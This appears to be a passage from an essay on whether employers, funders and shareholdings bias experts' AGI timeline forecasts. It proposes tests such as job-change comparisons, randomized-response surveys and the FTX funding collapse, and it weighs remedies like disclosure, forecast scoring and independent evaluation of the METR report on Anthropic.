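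Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolations from benchmarks with data from inside OpenAI and Google. One extrapolation put the time horizon of September's best models (the length of task they complete 80% of the time) at 26.7 hours. Naam's ratios imply about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google, and he finds that the gap is growing. His critics reply that some of the tasks staff gave to AI may have been impossible, and that Anthropic may be far ahead of both companies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, interprets METR's assessment of Anthropic as showing progress several months ahead of *AI 2027*. Naam and Mowshowitz use evidence from different companies, and Anthropic has published much less of it.

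Suppose, for a rough calculation, that AGI arrives when AI can complete half of all tasks of a certain length. One person sets that length at a month of work (167 hours), and another sets it at ten years (20,000 hours). The lower starting point, 2.7 hours, is a guess at the length at which AI can complete half of messy tasks. It is consistent with OpenAI's report that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours.

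| Horizon in November 2026 | Doubling time | Reaches a month of work | Reaches ten years of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 hours | 3.6 months | 2027 | 2029 |
| 2.7 hours | 3.6 months | 2028 | 2030 |
| 2.7 hours | 12 months | 2032 | 2039 |

A time horizon that starts ten times shorter on messy work than on software delays AGI by only a year if both grow equally fast. If the horizon on messy work grows more slowly, the delay can be a decade. Two honest people who accept every METR measurement could therefore name 2027 and 2039. There may also be no right task length to choose. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that benchmarks can rank models but can't show how far apart they are, so they can't show how far away AGI is.

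### Before and after a change of job

Another approach is to follow the same people as their income changes. Since 2023, Kokotajlo's forecast for AGI has moved later and Erdil's earlier, according to Forethought's essay, which predates this year's later revisions. Kokotajlo left a company whose shares might gain from early AGI. Erdil left Epoch, a nonprofit funded by safety donors, for a company that hopes to profit from automation. Both shifts are consistent with beliefs following income, but also with two people who started far apart learning from the same evidence. Erdil also seems to have begun shortening his timeline before he left Epoch.

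People also revise their forecasts a lot without changing jobs. Cotra's fourfold revision took less than two months. In November, METR's report on Anthropic changed the views of people with different employers at the same time. Tom Davidson, whose work on AI speeding up AI research was published by Open Philanthropy, made a "strong update" towards shorter timelines (Davidson 2026, *Updates from METR report*). Cotra called the report the most important update about AI risk in a couple of years (Cotra 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*).

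A good test would therefore compare people who change employer or funder with similar people who don't. LEAP is well suited to this because it questions the same panel for three years. In LEAP's eighth wave, the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question from summer 2025 about AI's impact on society by 2040. LEAP would also need to record who paid each panelist at each wave.

Suppose panelists who join AI companies move their median date for AGI five years earlier while the others move theirs three years earlier. The extra two years could have several causes:

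- If the shift began before they had the job offer, selection is the likelier explanation.
- If it began after they started work and lasted after they left and sold their shares, they probably learned something inside the company.
- If it began after they started and faded after they left and sold, their pay or their colleagues were probably influencing them.

The sample would have to be large. If changes in individual forecasts have a standard deviation of eight years, the average change for 30 people who switch jobs has a margin of error of about three years either way, so a two-year effect could easily go unnoticed.

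### Signed and anonymous answers

Selective reporting is easier to test. A survey could randomly assign AI safety researchers to give their predicted dates for AGI anonymously or under their own names. If the anonymous dates were later, that would support Taylor's charge of exaggeration. If they were earlier, that would suggest researchers publicly understate how soon they expect AGI. Equal answers would count against selective reporting but not against motivated reasoning, because someone whose incentives have shaped what she sincerely believes would give the same date either way.

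Some forecasting exercises already use anonymity. In the Delphi method, which *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reviews, experts answer in several rounds and receive anonymous feedback between rounds. This may reduce pressure from famous colleagues, but it doesn't measure that pressure unless the experts also give signed answers to compare.

In a field of a few thousand people, a job title and an employer can identify someone, so researchers may not trust a promise of anonymity. A coin toss can protect them. Each researcher tosses a coin in private. Anyone who gets heads answers yes. Anyone who gets tails says truthfully whether she has ever published a date earlier than the one she believed. No single yes reveals anything, but the total does:

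share who exaggerated = 2 × (share who answered yes) − 1

If 65% answer yes, about 30% have exaggerated. With 200 respondents, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points, which is wide but still enough to distinguish a rare habit from a common one. Asking the same question about giving dates later than the researcher believed would test for pressure in the other direction.

### When the money changes for other reasons

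People choose their jobs, so even a careful comparison of job changes can mislead. A better approach is to study people whose funding changed for reasons unrelated to AI. The obvious case is the collapse of FTX in November 2022, when AI safety grantees of its Future Fund suddenly lost their support.

The comparison would need AGI forecasts recorded before FTX collapsed, both from its grantees and from researchers whose funders survived, and new forecasts from the same two groups a year later. If the FTX group moved towards the dates favored by the funders it then had to ask for money, that would be good evidence that funders influenced its forecasts. If both groups moved by the same amount, that would suggest that researchers don't readily change their dates to suit a new funder.

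ChatGPT appeared in the same month, which probably also changed forecasts in both groups. The comparison allows for this only if both groups would have reacted to ChatGPT in the same way, which is doubtful if FTX had chosen people with unusual views. Researchers would also have to track down grantees who left the field when their money ran out, because counting only those who stayed would confuse changes in people's beliefs with changes in who remained in the group.

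Researchers could plan such a test in advance around Anthropic's lock-up, which lets staff sell their shares in stages, mostly on terms set before the listing. They could record staff members' AGI forecasts now and repeat the survey after the last stage, then compare any change with the change over the same period among OpenAI staff, who still can't sell freely. The comparison should include everyone allowed to sell, whether or not they do, because people who think AGI is far away may be quicker to sell.

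### How well the remedies work

Disclosure is the easiest remedy. Cotra opens her November post by saying that she works at METR, took no part in its Anthropic report and hasn't seen the unredacted version. She also thanks Greenblatt, Kokotajlo and Lifland for help or comments. From this, a reader who sees all four predicting fast progress can tell that they aren't four independent opinions.

But readers can't tell from a disclosure how much to adjust. Small investors, for example, tended to take analysts' "buy" ratings at face value. In medicine, disclosure has helped reviewers such as Cochrane compare sponsored trials with independent ones. A public record of forecasters' funders and shareholdings might likewise be most useful to people studying the whole field.

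Scoring forecasts has had some visible benefits. Cotra and Greenblatt both published specific expectations and then publicly explained how events had differed from them. In the tournament, the median of many forecasts was also considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, which failed to beat a simple continuation of current trends.

Accuracy scores are much less help in deciding whom to trust about AGI. In the tournament, accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with people's views on long-term risks, so picking the best scorers wouldn't have favored either side. Scoring forecasts about AGI also requires someone to decide when it has arrived. One tournament question was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. Some LEAP questions also depend on what other people will conclude,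 and these are easy to misreport. The institute revised its first LEAP report after the blogger titotal and others criticized how it had presented one of them (*Introducing LEAP*).

An evaluator can refuse payment from the companies it tests, but it still needs their permission to see unreleased models and internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how that dependence can limit what an evaluator publishes. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it was protecting information that could help other AI developers. METR could share its main conclusions and tell readers when a finding depended on redacted material.

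The arrangement gave outsiders far more information than they would otherwise have had, and several forecasters changed their dates because of it. But they had to take an important part on trust because, as Cotra notes, METR's reasons for thinking AI caused most of the speed-up are redacted. The report also came out two weeks before Anthropic's stock market listing, when evidence of rapid progress could have been worth a lot to the company. That doesn't make the conclusion wrong, and METR also published poor results for AI on judgment tasks, which is some evidence that it doesn't favor exciting findings. Letting a second evaluator see the redacted evidence would be a better safeguard than only refusing fees.

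A wider range of funders should help if the new ones want different things. LEAP found that forecasts hardly differ between professions, which suggests that adding funders might not change the average date much. This is weak evidence, though, because a computer scientist and an economist can have the same donor. Comparing forecasts by funder would be more informative, but the organizations best placed to do it have funding ties of their own. For example, Open Philanthropy recommended grants to the tournament's organizers. A donor with no AI shares and no public position on timelines could do a lot of good by paying for that comparison.
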